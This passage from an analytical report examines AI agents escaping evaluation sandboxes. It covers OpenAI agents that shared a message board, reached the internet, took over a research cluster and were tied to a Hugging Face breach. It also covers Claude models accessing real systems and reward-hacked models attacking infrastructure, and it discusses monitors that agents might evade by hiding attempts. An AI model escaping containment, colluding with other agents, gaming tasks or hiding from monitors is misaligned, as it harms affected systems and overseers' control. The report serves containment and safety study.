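| July 19–20 | Another alert led to agents that had taken control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the June 27 decision. The break-in began two weeks after that alert, and OpenAI stopped the tests about three weeks after the alert. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 response.

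The repairs in early July dealt mainly with specific weaknesses and left the basic arrangement in place. Agents could still write to a server that other agents could read, and that server could still reach the internet. By July 8, the agents had both a message board and internet access again.

OpenAI now plans to run high-risk code in virtual machines with two independent sets of network limits, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that candidates can reach. If one layer fails, the next should still hold, but two layers that depend on the same server or credentials are not really independent.

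On June 27, the test continued after an alert unless somebody decided to stop it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work and waste some computing time, but missing a real alert may lead to irreversible damage.

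The test itself was another cause, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. A search can do the same by ensuring that candidates that give up score better than candidates that break the rules.

The changes have delayed training at OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. There was little outside scrutiny of whether the planned changes are sufficient. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR, spent six days at OpenAI, but its review did not cover the planned changes.

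### Is a better sandbox enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) tries to weigh the arguments that such incidents have provoked. People disagree about whether the failures were ordinary mistakes, whether ordinary software can contain capable agents at all, and how much to rely on training and monitoring.

#### Misconfiguration

The evidence that ordinary mistakes open these gaps comes mainly from incidents at Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that somebody had left internet access open in a testing partner's environment, so the models didn't have to break out of it. A later Anthropic assessment counts four incidents, all in the same partner's tests. In a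 scan of the company's records, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Checking the connection before each test would have prevented these incidents. The instructions made things worse by telling Claude that it had no internet access, which may have led it to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks testers to state a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", because a rule still applies if the sandbox is faulty.

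OpenAI also made avoidable mistakes. Green notes that the company rebuilt its package server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But misconfiguration can't explain the whole incident, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got through partly by using previously unknown flaws. In September 2026, after the first round of repairs, OpenAI again paused training of an internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot.

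Mistakes are hard to eliminate entirely, even when each one is easy to fix. If one environment in 100 has a serious error, a company with 200 environments has an 87% chance of having at least one. Automatic checks before every run are therefore more useful than a single careful inspection.

#### Software that is too large to trust

Other people think ordinary operating systems and virtual machines have too much code to contain a capable agent. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model with strong hacking skills escaped from off-the-shelf virtual machines, but not from the much smaller Firecracker in the time it had. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees that off-the-shelf virtual machines won't work.

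Smaller software is probably safer because fewer lines of code leave fewer places for flaws. But Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel, and a test without an escape doesn't prove that none is possible.

In Anthropic's experience, by contrast, standard components held. But its account, from May 2026, mostly concerns agents doing ordinary work, while the Trail of Bits model had instructions to escape. The two findings are compatible if standard software usually holds against an agent that isn't trying hard to get out, but a search that rewards persistence needs a stronger guarantee than that.

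Proofs are the best answer to this objection where they exist, because a correct proof covers every program, including those written by an agent looking for a flaw. Lightweight Fault Isolation has a proved checker, but nobody has proved a whole Linux system secure. An agent can also look for places where the real machine doesn't match a proof's assumptions.

#### Training and monitoring

The third view is that containment has to work together with training and monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A search that rewards cheating can therefore make its candidates harder to contain.

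Instructions also help. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. But if such a measure reduced the rate from 10% of trials to 0.1%, a search with 250,000 trials would still include about 250 attempts, so it would still need a boundary.

Better training hasn't removed that need. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases designed to tempt them, though after doing so they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

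Monitoring can catch an escape in progress. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on the tests in which the incident occurred. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so effectively in June.

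Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If an alert lowers a candidate's score during training, the search favours candidates that avoid alerts, and some may do so by hiding their attempts. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to reduce this incentive.

The record fits the third view best. Configuration checks would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and a smaller trusted base would have given OpenAI's agents fewer flaws to find. But neither company could have known it had found every flaw, so both also needed a reliable way to notice an escape and stop it. Training and monitoring only make damage less likely, so they can't make a substrate harmless by the formal definition, but they are useful because the designer may be wrong about the boundary.

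### What disconnection would cost

The most reliable way to keep candidates off the internet is to have no cable or radio link that leads there. Thompson's search could have run this way with almost no extra effort, since it needed only a chip, a tone generator and a desktop computer.

A search run by a language model also needs access to that model. Anthropic's guidelines for outside testers allow one connection, to the model's own interface, and keep the access keys outside the sandbox. To remove that connection, the operators would have to run the model on disconnected machines with expensive processors. Those machines would hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights are among an AI company's most valuable data, so they would need their own protection from the candidates.

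Copying software onto disconnected machines in advance can cost much less than waiting for something that nobody thought to copy. At 200 megabytes per second, copying 2 terabytes of packages takes less than three hours. If a search uses 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each, one day's delay costs $48,000.

Some searches need live websites or other outside services, which disconnected machines can only simulate.

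Disconnected agents can still share state or tamper with a scorer on the same network. Their result also has to come out eventually, and the commit point is when somebody carries it to a connected machine. A person can check a ten-line scheduling rule at that point, but not a million-line program.

For tests of hacking ability, removing the network connection is probably worth the inconvenience, because the tasks and packages can be prepared in advance and the candidates are skilled at finding the flaws that a connection would expose. OpenAI has chosen a less restrictive compromise, which bars high-risk code from the internet but lets it use a service that supplies stored internet content when a task requires it. That service is now part of the trusted base, as the package server was.
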